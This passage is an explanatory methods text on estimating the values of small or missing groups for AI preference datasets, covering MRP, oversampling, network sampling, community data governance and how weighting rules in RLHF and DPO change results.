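Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) can also perform well for small groups in simulations. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Gao, Kennedy and Simpson, 2022) simulated a large trial of a teaching programme in American schools. For groups as small as 1.3% of the population, MRP estimated the programme's effect with less bias and less random error than standard methods. The study concerns school grades rather than opinions, and it reports limitations for schools outside the sample.

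The simulation's result depends on the population the analyst invents, so the makers of a value dataset should try several. At least one should include a small group whose views differ from those of demographically similar groups. If every invented minority holds the views the model would predict, the simulation mostly shows that the model works when its assumptions are true.

### Comparing estimates with an outside benchmark

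Real opinions provide a harder test, but only when the right answer is known. An election or referendum gives that answer for votes, and a very large survey can give it for other questions. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, found 89 policy questions that had each been asked of at least 25,000 people in large American surveys. They treated the respondents to each question as the whole population, drew 200 samples of 1,500 people, and used MRP to estimate opinion in every state.

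They then calculated the correlation between the estimates and the true state results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation for each question ranged from 0.09 to 0.91, with a median of 0.56, and was below 0.5 on 33 of the 89 questions. Direct estimates from samples of this size were usually worse.

Accuracy depended on two things. One was how well the model's facts about each state, its presidential vote and its share of religious conservatives, predicted opinion there. The other was how much states differed in the first place. How well age, race, sex and education predicted individual answers made little difference. In separate simulations, Buttice and Highton varied the two important conditions independently:

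| State-level predictors | Differences between states | Average correlation | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 0.17 | 85% |
| Weak | Large | 0.61 | 80% |
| Strong | Small | 0.66 | 91% |
| Strong | Large | 0.87 | 79% |

Thirteen of the real questions were about abortion, gay rights or stem cell research, and MRP did much better on them (0.81) than on the rest (0.51). This is somewhat encouraging for value datasets, which often include such questions. But MRP did better on them because voting and religion predict these opinions well. Nobody has shown that voting and religion also predict whether people want a chatbot to be blunt or polite, so an analyst can't assume that the same predictors will suit every question.

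The political scientists Jeff Lax and Justin Phillips objected that the study makes MRP look worse than it is. Even with 25,000 respondents, the "true" value for a small place may come from ten people or fewer, and errors in that value make MRP look less accurate. By their calculation, allowing for this improves MRP's measured performance by about a third. They agreed that performance still varies and that an analyst with a single survey can't tell how good the estimates are. In the same exchange, Buttice and Highton (2013) reported that they tried several ways to check estimates without the true values and found none that worked consistently.

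Ratings of chatbot replies can't be checked against an election result. But the makers of a dataset can add a question that a census or large official survey also asks, such as how often people attend religious services, and compare the answers for each group. A large error would be a clear sign of a problem with the sample or the model, but a small error is weaker evidence that the estimates can be trusted, because the model may predict religious attendance well and ratings of chatbot replies badly.

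### Why uncertainty ranges can be too narrow

An inaccurate estimate does less harm if its uncertainty range is wide enough to include the true value. To measure coverage, which is how often the ranges include the true value, an analyst needs many estimates whose true values are known from a simulation or a large survey. Checking accuracy can't replace this test, because in Buttice and Highton's table the ranges were least reliable in the condition with the most accurate estimates.

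When population data omit a trait that affects people's answers, an estimate's 95% range can miss the truth almost every time. Li and Si (2022), in *Embedded multilevel regression and poststratification*, simulated a population of 10,000 with four such traits. The population table recorded only three, so classical MRP left out the fourth. In groups where the fourth trait was more or less common in the sample than in the population, the 95% ranges contained the truth in at most 0.5% of samples. With versions of MRP that estimated the missing counts, the ranges contained it in at least 87%.

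The classical estimates were off by at least 3.3 points. That would be reasonable for a small group, but the samples averaged about 4,100 people, and the uncertainty ranges were too narrow to allow for such an error. For groups defined only by the three recorded traits, classical MRP did about as well as the corrected versions.

In Kim's comparison, more data made coverage worse. Over all eight questions, MRP's 95% ranges contained the true value 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% of the time with 800, although the estimates themselves became much more accurate. Additional respondents reduce random error, and the ranges shrink accordingly. They do not remove a systematic error that comes from a wrong assumption in the model. A hypothetical estimate with a constant systematic error of 3 points shows the effect:

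| Respondents | Standard error | Typical total error | Coverage of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 points | 6.7 points | 92% |
| 200 | 3 points | 4.2 points | 83% |
| 800 | 1.5 points | 3.4 points | 48% |

Kim's drop is much smaller, presumably because the systematic error is small for most groups. Some of the drop may come from weighting, because Kim's model estimates the unweighted share of users in each group, while the benchmark is the weighted share. The two differ by 2 points on average. Coverage was also lowest, at 68% with 100 respondents, where almost everybody or almost nobody used a service.

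Changes over time add another systematic error. When Kim compared estimates from the 2024 data with the 2025 survey, coverage fell to 69% with 50 respondents and 52% with 800. Opinions about AI may well change faster than messenger use, so a range calculated from last year's answers is not very reliable for describing this year's opinions.

Average coverage can also hide a group whose ranges never contain the true value. The invented group has a true agreement of 80% and a predicted agreement of 50%. With 20 respondents, its Fay–Herriot range extends about 10 points either side of the estimate. Even if all 20 agreed, the top of the range would be only 75%, so the coverage for this group is zero. If the ranges for the other 39 groups contained the truth 97% of the time, the average for all 40 would still be about 95%, and the method would appear to work as intended.

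### When demographic traits do not predict values

All these methods estimate a sparse group's values from people who resemble it on the recorded traits. They are therefore least accurate for a group whose values differ from those of demographically similar people, perhaps because of a religious teaching or a shared history that the survey didn't ask about.

Age and sex explained a good deal in Kim's survey of media use, but demographic traits explained little of the disagreement about sexist or unsafe text in the studies by Mohammadi and colleagues and by Saakyan and colleagues. Such judgements therefore look less predictable than media use, and Kim's results for hidden groups are probably too optimistic for many questions about values.

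Survey data can't show whether an estimate is wrong for a group with no respondents. If the invented group is entirely offline, the survey collects the same answers from everyone else whether 50% or 80% of the group agrees, so the model produces the same estimate. Hiding other groups' answers to test the model can't confirm that estimate either, because the test can only include groups that a survey has reached.

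The analyst should compare each group's own result with the model's prediction before combining them, because even a few responses can hint at an error. A large gap may be due to chance, but it shows where further interviews would be most useful.

### When to publish, flag or withhold an estimate

The US health statistics centre's limit on the width of a range works for direct estimates but not for modelled ones. If the invented group has no respondents, the model's range of 38% to 62% is 24 points wide and would pass the centre's 30-point limit. The range is narrow because of the model's assumptions, so the analyst needs to test those assumptions.

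A value dataset needs a rule that also depends on where an estimate comes from. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and the dataset's makers should fix them before seeing the results. Confidentiality rules always take precedence.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Publish | The group has an effective sample of at least 30, from more than one place or recruitment channel. Its own result is compatible with the model's prediction. In tests on similar groups, the method clearly beat the overall average and its 95% ranges contained the truth at least 90% of the time. |
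| Flag | The group has respondents but fails one of these conditions, or nobody has run the tests. The dataset prints the group's own result and range beside the modelled ones, with the number of respondents and their share of the estimate. |
| Withhold | The group has no respondents, or so few that reversing their answers would hardly change the estimate. The method did no better than the overall average on similar groups, or its ranges usually missed the truth. |

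An exception seems reasonable when the method has repeatedly predicted results for hidden groups of the same kind, as MRP did for Kim's age groups. The makers can then publish a figure for a group without respondents, provided they label it a prediction. Success with age groups does not justify the same exception for a religious minority.

An estimate can be accurate enough for one purpose but not another. A 10-point error matters little to a researcher deciding which groups to interview next, but a developer who trains a model on the estimate may teach it the wrong majority view.

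With 20 respondents, the invented group falls under "flag". Its own answers give 80%, with a range of 56% to 94%, while the model gives 59%, with a range of about 50% to 69%. Readers who see both can tell that the group may be unusual and that the model has pulled its estimate towards everyone else's. With 5 respondents, the model gives 53%, with a range of about 42% to 64%. That range is narrower than the 28% to 99% from the group's own answers, but it doesn't contain the true value of 80%. The makers should withhold that estimate and look for more members of the group.

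## Recruiting more people from missing groups

If the invented group had 200 respondents instead of 20, its own answers would get a weight of about 0.82 in the shrinkage formula, and its estimate would rise from 59% to about 75%, much closer to the true 80%. But interviews are expensive, and a better model can often improve estimates for small groups for less money.

### When interviews are worth more than a better model

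With 20 respondents in each of the invented survey's 40 groups, the final estimates are typically off by about 5.0 points. If adding a trait to the model halved the typical gap between true values and predictions, from 6 points to 3, that error would fall to 2.8. Keeping the old model and interviewing 180 more people in every group would reduce it to 2.6, but would take 7,200 more interviews.

But the better model can make the estimate for an unusual group worse. If it still predicts 50% for the invented group, the group's estimate falls from 59% to 53%, because the group's own answers now get less weight. New interviews therefore help most in groups like this one and in groups with no respondents.

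### Oversampling on a fixed budget

Oversampling means giving members of a small group a higher chance of selection than everyone else. If the budget covers 2,000 interviews, the makers could hold 200 with the group and 1,800 with other people. The unweighted result would then be 53% agreement, because the group makes up 10% of the sample instead of 1%. To correct this, each respondent gets a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

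group members: 1% / 10% = 0.1

everyone else: 99% / 90% = 1.1

The weighted total is 50.3%, as it should be. The table shows what different splits do to the 95% margins of error.

| Interviews in the group | Interviews with others | Margin for the group's own answers | Group's estimate after shrinkage | National margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,980 | ±17.5 points | 59% | ±2.2 points |
| 100 | 1,900 | ±7.8 | 71% | ±2.2 |
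| 200 | 1,800 | ±5.5 | 75% | ±2.3 |
| 500 | 1,500 | ±3.5 | 78% | ±2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±2.5 | 79% | ±3.1 |

Moving 180 interviews to the group widens the national margin of error by only a tenth of a point. The trade-off is worse if the group's members are hard to find. If each interview with them costs five times the usual amount, 200 interviews would use half the budget, leaving 1,000 interviews for everyone else and a national margin of error of ±3.1 points.

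Pollsters routinely recruit extra people from small groups. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a telephone survey that included 543 Hispanic Americans among 2,245 respondents, up from 291 in a survey of about the same size three months earlier. Under the formula for a simple random sample, this narrows the margin of error for Hispanic respondents from ±5.7 to ±4.2 percentage points. Pew then weighted them down from 24% of the sample to about 15%, their share of the population. In a survey on religion, Pew interviewed 316 people in Wyoming, where an ordinary design would have reached about 63.

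### Lists, neighbourhoods and old surveys

An interviewer who contacts people at random has to screen about 20,000 of them to find 200 members of a 1% group. A membership list, such as a congregation's register, avoids most of this work. But the register omits believers who never joined and may omit those who have drifted away, and the values of these people probably differ from those of active members.

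Interviewing in areas where many members live also saves work. Suppose 60% of the invented group live in a few districts where they make up a fifth of residents. Finding 200 of them there takes only about 1,000 contacts. But if 90% of members in those districts agree with the statement and 65% of members elsewhere do, a survey done only there will estimate agreement at 90% when the true figure for the whole group is 80%. The survey's margin of about ±4 points doesn't account for this error. The makers need some interviews outside the districts, with higher weights, even though each one takes far more work.

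Pooling several years of a survey requires no new fieldwork. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* combines rounds of the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, from 2016 to 2024. It warns that weights designed to make the whole sample representative don't necessarily make a small group within it representative. The group may need its own weights, based on known figures for its members' age or education. Pooling can also hide change over time. Ten annual rounds of the invented survey would include about 200 group members, but if agreement had risen by 2 points a year to 80% in the latest round, the pooled figure would be 71%.

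### Interviewing people who are offline or cannot read

None of these methods reaches people who are offline if the questionnaire is still a web form. Face-to-face interviewers can reach them, but travel is expensive, and people may adjust their answers to suit the interviewer or relatives in the room. Telephone interviews avoid the travel but exclude people without a phone. Where a household shares a phone, they may over-represent whoever usually answers it.

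Automated voice interviews could make phone surveys cheaper. Maurya (2026), in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, compared six ways of asking 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar the same ten questions. Of these women, 38% had no formal schooling and another 44% had only primary education. The questions began with age and ended with contraception and who decides whether to have another child.

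| Method | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Paper questionnaire, read aloud by a local volunteer | 60 | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
| Voice interview on a web page | 45 | 68% |
| Automated phone interview in standard Hindi | 60 | 74% |
| Phone interview with respectful greetings, slower speech and reminders that questions are optional | 45 | 83% |
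| The same, with local forms of address and murmurs such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

Local health workers had chosen the voice and the forms of address. The volunteer with the paper questionnaire also read the questions aloud, so illiteracy alone can't explain why the phone did better. Some women may have preferred to discuss menstruation with a stranger's voice than with someone from the area.

The result is promising, but the evidence is weak. Each of 21 volunteers used one method with 15 women. Logistics rather than chance determined which method each volunteer used, so the women may have differed between methods. The gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Even with all the methods combined, only 27% of the women answered the last question. Maurya also didn't check whether the answers were sincere, and a friendly voice that murmurs approval might encourage people to agree.

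Neither the women nor the health workers knew that the interviewer was an AI. Maurya acknowledges that this limits informed consent and plans to test telling participants. Hiding that the interviewer is an AI would be hard to defend in a survey of attitudes to AI.

### Sampling through personal networks

Some groups have no list of members and are not concentrated in one neighbourhood, and people in them may not want to identify themselves to a stranger. Health researchers often reach these groups through respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. *Respondent Driven Sampling* explains that researchers choose a few first participants, or "seeds", and usually give each one three coupons to pass on. Participants receive one payment for the interview and another for each person they recruit. The recruits get coupons too, and recruitment continues in waves. If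 five seeds and all their recruits each bring in three people, the third wave takes the total to 5 + 15 + 45 + 135 = 200.

People who know many other members are more likely to receive a coupon. Analysts therefore ask participants how many members they know and give well-connected people less weight. Someone who knows 40 members would typically count a quarter as much as someone who knows 10. People are poor at estimating these numbers. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) examined 53 samples recruited this way, with 36,547 participants, and found that answers became imprecise once people knew more than 15 others. Members who know nobody else in the group can't receive a coupon.

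Friends also tend to resemble each other, so each new recruit adds less information than a randomly chosen person would. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites a simulation based on 85 real networks, in which the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample and the usual uncertainty ranges were much too narrow. With that much variance, 200 network recruits from the invented group would add only as much information as 20 to 40 randomly chosen members. The resulting estimate would be between 59% and 64% instead of 75%, and at the low end the new fieldwork would not change it.

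Researchers can check for part of this problem by measuring whether people tend to recruit others like themselves. *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs* compared how often recruits shared a trait with their recruiter to how often they would by chance. A ratio near 1 means that people recruited others regardless of that trait. The makers of a value dataset could calculate the same ratio for people's answers. If people who agree with a statement recruit mainly others who agree, the result depends heavily on who the seeds were. Recruiting entirely online is easier to organise, but again excludes offline members.

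### Working with community organisations

Community organisations know people whom survey companies would struggle to find, and can explain what those people would want to be asked. The largest recent attempt to use this knowledge to judge chatbots is Samiksha, an Indian project by Microsoft Research, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, a company that pays people in low-income communities for data work.

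*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot. Five organisations told the researchers what people ask about health. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam then wrote questions from their own experience for 10 rupees per question, and 23 people, many of whom had also written questions, judged chatbots' answers for 20 rupees per judgement. The researchers did not pay the organisations but plan to do so in future. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) describes the full project, which consulted 14 organisations and collected 23,785 questions in 11 languages and about 150,000 human judgements. At the pilot's rate, those judgements would cost about 3 million rupees, or a little over $30,000, excluding training and supervision.

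The raters' responses changed estimates of how well models perform. In the pilot, two AI judges' scores correlated at 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with human scores, so a developer who replaced the raters with a model would have measured something else. In the full project, GPT-5 came last of 14 models when people rated answers one at a time, but second when they compared two answers side by side. Raters also caught errors that a general test could miss, such as Bengali answers that recommended Bangladeshi payment apps instead of Indian ones.

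The participants also changed the project's methods. In the pilot, they had trouble judging whether medical answers were accurate, so the full project instead asked whether they would trust an answer. It is less clear whether the results have changed any model. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, a post by the Collective Intelligence Project, mentions interest from AI companies but no specific change. It also names Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka as countries that want to try the method.

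This way of recruiting has its own biases. Fourteen of the pilot's 15 question writers had at least an undergraduate education, and all 15 were aged 19 to 36. The 11 languages are among India's most widely spoken, so speakers of small languages are still missing. Sample questions also influenced what people wrote. After seeing one about snake bites, several asked about rat bites. Some representatives of organisations also pointed out that staff are not the organisation's members, saying "We cannot speak on behalf of users".

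A larger Karya project, Sanmati, reached people whom most datasets miss. According to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025), 20,000 low-income women in eight states spent two and a half years helping identify gender bias in six languages, including Bhojpuri. Their work produced more than 15,000 sentences for a test that Karya had not yet built. Neither project drew a random sample, so both are better for finding mistakes in models than for estimating what percentage of a group holds a view.

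### When being counted can do harm

Some communities have good reasons not to take part. If 200 people from a community of 1,000 adults answer a survey, a neighbour may recognise a respondent by their age, occupation and turn of phrase. Hiding small counts reduces this risk, but statistics that identify no one can still harm a group. In 1942, the US Army used census counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood to plan their removal from the West Coast. A government hostile to a religious minority could similarly use a dataset of the minority's values to find where opposition is strongest.

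Many Indigenous people also object to losing control of what they share. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) describes a workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who compares today's data and AI systems to colonial claims on land. Craig warns against giving data to companies that "don't care about us" and wants Māori to keep control of it.

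The best-known statement of this position is the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous data networks drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018, according to ELOKA, an Arctic data service. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* says that Indigenous peoples must be able to benefit from data about them, that others must respect their authority to control it, and that their rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) acknowledges a tension with open data and machine learning. When anyone can download a dataset, Indigenous peoples lose most of the control that the second principle requires.

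Staying out of these datasets also carries risks. A chatbot will answer questions about Māori customs even if no Māori took part in its training or testing, and its developer will then probably rely on what other people wrote. This is a strong reason to invite communities to take part, but a weak reason to include them without their consent, because they bear the risks of either choice.

Better terms could reduce the conflict. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that a UNESCO meeting in September 2026 proposed "data commons" where communities set the conditions for access and use. This would work best for value datasets used to test models, because a community could keep its questions and answers, score models itself and stop whenever it liked. Training is harder to reverse, because deleting someone's answers from a file doesn't remove their influence from a model already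 trained on them.

### Recording a refusal

Canada's census shows why the reason for a gap matters. Statistics Canada asks First Nations for permission before counting people on their reserves. *Nations continue to hold out on census* (Narine, 2009) reports that 22 reserves refused in 2006 and that about 40,000 First Nations people went uncounted. The chief of Wahta Mohawk, one of those reserves, said, "We question what the data is being used for." But Statistics Canada's *Census Profile* lists only 18 refusals that year. The count may have failed for some other reason on the other four reserves.

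Statistics Canada now publishes the reason for every gap in its census. Its *Incompletely enumerated reserves and settlements* lists 63 places for 2021, compared with 14 in 2016. Refusals account for only part of the increase. Twenty-five of the 63 places, including Wahta Mohawk, had not given permission for the count. In the other 38 the count could not be completed, and the agency says that pandemic restrictions and forest fires contributed. It leaves all 63 out of its tables and marks the larger areas that contain them.

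A value dataset needs the same distinction, because each reason calls for a different response:

| What the dataset records | What its makers should do |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked the group | Recruit members, and until then treat any modelled figure as a prediction |
| Members could not take part, for example because of language or a flood | Remove the obstacle and ask again |
| Individuals declined | Respect their choice, and check whether those who declined differ from those who answered |
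| The community's own governing body declined | Publish no separate figure for the community, and return only on terms it accepts |

When a community has refused, as in the last row, researchers should also not publish a modelled estimate for it. The estimate would override the refusal and could be badly wrong. Leaving a small community out hardly changes the national figure.

A governing body doesn't always speak for everyone, so some members may want to take part even if it declines. Dataset makers can accept them as individuals in a general survey, where they count towards the national total, without labelling their answers as the community's view. The makers should ask the community before recording its refusal by name, since a public list of groups that declined can attract unwanted attention.

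## Combining the groups and reporting who is missing

Once the makers of a dataset have an estimate or a recorded gap for each group, they usually combine the groups into one result, such as a national percentage or a reward model. In its simplest form, this is a weighted average:

combined result = Σ (group's weight × group's answer)

The groups' weights add up to 100%. A group's weight can depend on how many answers it gave, how many of its members took part, how many groups there are, or how large the group is in the population. The choice of weights can change which option wins.

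### Four ways to weight three groups

Suppose 200 people compare blunt chatbot replies with gentle ones, and younger people each rate more pairs than older people do. The invented group again makes up 1% of the population, and its members count only in that group, whatever their age.

| Group | Share of population | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Choose the gentle reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 39% | 120 | 30 | 40% |
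| Older people | 60% | 60 | 10 | 58% |
| Invented group | 1% | 20 | 10 | 80% |

The next table shows the combined support for gentle replies under four rules, with and without the invented group.

| Rule | Weight of the invented group | Support for gentle replies | Support if the group is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per answer | 4.5% | 44.3% | 42.6% |
| Equal weight per person | 10% | 49.4% | 46.0% |
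| Equal weight per group | 33.3% | 59.3% | 49.0% |
| Population share | 1% | 51.2% | 50.9% |

Blunt replies win under the first two rules and gentle replies under the other two. Pooling all the comparisons weights them by answer, so younger people supply 82% of the evidence. Counting each person once stops prolific raters from dominating, but younger people still make up 60% of the raters.

Population shares are the right weights for finding out what the public as a whole would choose. Equal group weights suit aims such as finding a reply that is acceptable across communities, but the result then depends on how the analyst draws the groups. For example, splitting younger people into two groups with the same views would lower support for gentle replies from 59.3% to 54.5%.

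The groups also must not overlap. Wu and Bodhwani warn against applying the population-share formula to overlapping groups. If "women" and "young people" were both groups, a young woman would count twice.

The choice of weighting sometimes matters little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives averages for 44 cases, first weighting each pair of answers equally and then each annotator equally, and the two results differ by less than one point in every category.

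Equal weight per answer does not guarantee equal influence either. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds that the usual way of training a reward model gives uncertain people too much influence and confident people too little, compared with a simple average of people's preferences. In its idealised setting, a person's weight is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing one reply over the other. This average is 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) for someone who is always equally likely to choose either reply, and 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) for someone who picks the same kind of reply nine times out of ten. A small group with firm convictions could therefore lose influence even if its members rate as many pairs as everyone else.

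### What a dropped group counts for

In the example, dropping the invented group changes the winner from gentle to blunt under equal group weights. The other rules give the group too little weight to change the winner.

Leaving a group out of a total amounts to guessing its answer. The analyst rescales the remaining weights to 100%, which gives the same result as keeping the group and assuming that its members answer like the weighted average of everyone else. For example, two equally weighted groups at 40% and 58% average 49%. Adding a third group with the same weight at 49% gives (40% + 58% + 49%) / 3, which is still 49%.

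Rules designed to protect the worst-served group cannot help a group that is missing from the data. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained Gemma, a small Google model, on international survey questions, treating each country as one group. Each answer the model gave received a score for each country, based on how well the answer matched opinion there. They combined the scores by taking the average, minimum or maximum, or by using an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries whose opinions the model has so far matched badly.

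When the model had to predict percentages, the four rules often gave nearly the same results. When it had to rank the answer options and was scored on each option it put in the right place, the adaptive rule had the best average, 0.61 compared with 0.58 for plain averaging. But the worst-served country did slightly better under plain averaging (0.47 compared with 0.45). A country without survey data has no score, so it cannot be identified as the worst-served, and a national score does not show how well the model serves a minority within the country.

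It can also be hard to tell which group is worst served. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examined prediction models built on American Community Survey data. In 58% of the cases compared, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy differed between two runs of the same standard model. The runs used different random seeds, which also changed the sampled records.

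### Low scores hidden by the average

Tests on preference data show what giving every answer equal weight can hide. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model from Meta on PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to people's choices without a separate reward model. They then measured the model's preference margin on new comparisons. This margin is how much more probability, on a logarithmic scale, the model assigns to the reply a person chose than to the one they rejected.

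In both datasets, education groups with few comparisons tended to have lower margins than the overall average. An average that weighted every comparison equally hid this, because those groups hardly affected it. The gap was easier to see when each education group had equal weight, although that average was still usually higher than the small groups' margins.

The evidence for any single group is limited. Imai and colleagues sampled 425 test comparisons per dataset, so a group with 2% of the comparisons would have had about eight. The same pattern appeared in two datasets, which makes it less likely to be due to chance, but the test is worth repeating with more comparisons from the small groups.

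Their remedy, MixDPO, works without information about who belongs to which group. Ordinary DPO assumes that everyone's choices respond equally strongly to a difference in quality between two replies. MixDPO instead learns a distribution of strengths from the data, which reduces the influence of ambiguous choices but not of clear ones. In a test on PRISM with another small model, Pythia, MixDPO raised the margins on both kinds of average. A GPT-4 judge preferred the MixDPO model's replies to those of a shared baseline in 60% or 62% of cases, depending on the form of the distribution, compared with 51% for ordinary DPO.

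The method can also make a model perform worse. On an older Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, one form of the distribution reduced Pythia's win rate from 69% to 58%. Like ordinary DPO, the method doesn't help a group with no comparisons.

### Drawing a representative panel from a skewed pool

A more direct remedy is to choose whose answers to use. Organisers of citizens' assemblies do this by sortition, a lottery among volunteers with quotas that make the assembly resemble the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons.

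They set quotas to match US adults on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a category with 20% of adults needed between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could satisfy every quota had 145 members. Among all lotteries over such panels, the software chose the one that made the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This keeps people with rare traits from having almost no chance of being selected.

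Sana and colleagues then trained Llama models on different versions of the data:

| Version | Raters | Comparisons | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,394 | 57,750 | Equal per comparison |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | By each rater's chance of selection |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | Equal per panel member |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | Not stated |

The test of the models used the 75 principles that members of the American public had helped write for *Collective Constitutional AI*. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times. With the largest model, the hard panel's answers beat those of the full version 61.8% of the time and those of PRISM's own US sample 57.6% of the time. The soft panel's answers beat those of the full version only 52.0% of the time (95% range 50.6% to 53.4%). The order was the same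 for two smaller models.

The large gap between the two panels is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over many lotteries, the hard and soft panels have the same training objective. Better representation alone therefore probably doesn't explain the hard panel's advantage. They drew only one hard panel, which may have been lucky. They also trained every version for the same number of steps, so the model trained on each of the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full data. Shorter training for the small datasets left the order unchanged and narrowed the gaps slightly, but it still repeated each panel comparison about 12 times. The soft panel's 52.0% is therefore a safer guide to what demographic balance achieves, though it also includes the effect of giving equal weight to people instead of comparisons.

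Sortition also can't select people who are missing from the pool. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US group, and 27 came from its British group. A British Protestant could fill an American Protestant's seat. Sana and colleagues set no quotas for people who had answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", because those quotas could have made it impossible to form a panel.

The invented group should get one or two of the 145 seats. If nobody from the group were in the pool, no panel could meet the group's quota, and the researchers would have to remove the quota to draw a panel. The soft panel could not represent the group either. If the pool had only one member of the group, that person's opinions would have to stand for the whole group.

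### Equal weights for simulated groups

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared group weights directly, but a language model generated the groups' answers. For each country and survey question, the method selects relevant traits, such as age, gender and religion, and lists the groups formed by combining them. It estimates each group's share of the population by treating the traits as independent. A language model then writes several points of view for each group and turns them into percentages for the answer options.

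The researchers combined the groups in three ways and compared the results with real survey answers for 28,763 country-question pairs. The table gives the average distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model that answered | Population share | Equal per group | More weight for smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
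| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights did best for every model, but they improved on population shares by at most 3%. The last two columns are nearly identical because the rule meant to favour smaller groups barely does so. With the average of about 32 groups per question, a group with 10% of the population gets a weight of 2.9% and one with 1% gets 3.2%.

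Weighting groups by their population shares would give the right total if the groups' answers and shares were right, so the poorer results from this weighting point to errors in one or both. Wu and colleagues suggest that the method estimates large groups less accurately. For Qwen2.5, error tended to grow with group weight, but only weakly. The rank correlation was between −0.01 and 0.06 on the main set of questions, depending on how rich the countries were, and between 0.07 and 0.14 on health and environment questions.

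They measured this error against the whole country's answers, not the group's own, so a correct estimate of 80% for the invented group would count as a large error. Still, big groups should resemble their country more than small ones do, so the pattern suggests that something is wrong with the estimates for big groups. It doesn't justify giving real survey groups equal weights when the aim is a national total.

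The simulation can also omit groups, because a language model removes combinations of traits that it rates implausible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can exclude real minorities.

### Leaving a group out, filling it in or reporting a range

When a group has no usable answers, an analyst can leave it out, fill it in with a model's prediction, or report every result that its unknown answers would allow. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the last of these to people who don't respond to election polls. The limits are

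lowest possible share = observed share of population × their agreement

highest possible share = lowest possible share + missing share of population

If 24% of people are unobserved and 55% of the rest agree, the true share is between 0.76 × 55% = 41.8% and 41.8% + 24% = 65.8%, so the survey can't show whether a majority agrees. (Marbach's bounds, by contrast, deal with missing population counts rather than missing answers.)

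The width of the range equals the missing share, so interviewing more of the people the survey already reaches doesn't narrow it. Dominitz and Manski recommend that a pollster who knows nothing about the missing people publish the midpoint, here 53.8%, with a total margin of error:

total margin = ½ × √(observed share² / respondents + missing share²)

This is the largest typical error from chance and missing people combined. It is 12.6 points with 100 respondents and 12.0 with 2,000, and it would still be 12.0 with a million.

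Worst-case limits can be too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski discuss a *New York Times* poll from the summer of 2024 that reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. The newspaper gave a margin of error of ±2.8 points. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his true share could have been anything from 0.7% to 99.4%.

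The analyst can narrow the range by stating an assumption. In the example with 24% missing, if the missing people's agreement rate differs from everyone else's by at most 20 percentage points, the overall rate is between 50.2% and 59.8%, so a majority agrees. Readers who think the difference could be larger can use their own figure.

For the invented group, the three options look like this:

| Option | National total (truth 50.3%) | Group's own figure (truth 80%) |
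|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 50.0% | None |
| Fill it in with the model | 50.0% | 50%, with a range of 38% to 62% |
| Report worst-case limits | 49.5% to 50.5% | 0% to 100% |

All three work well for the total. For the group itself, only the model gives an informative figure, and that figure is off by 30 points. The worst-case range correctly shows how little information the survey provides about the group.

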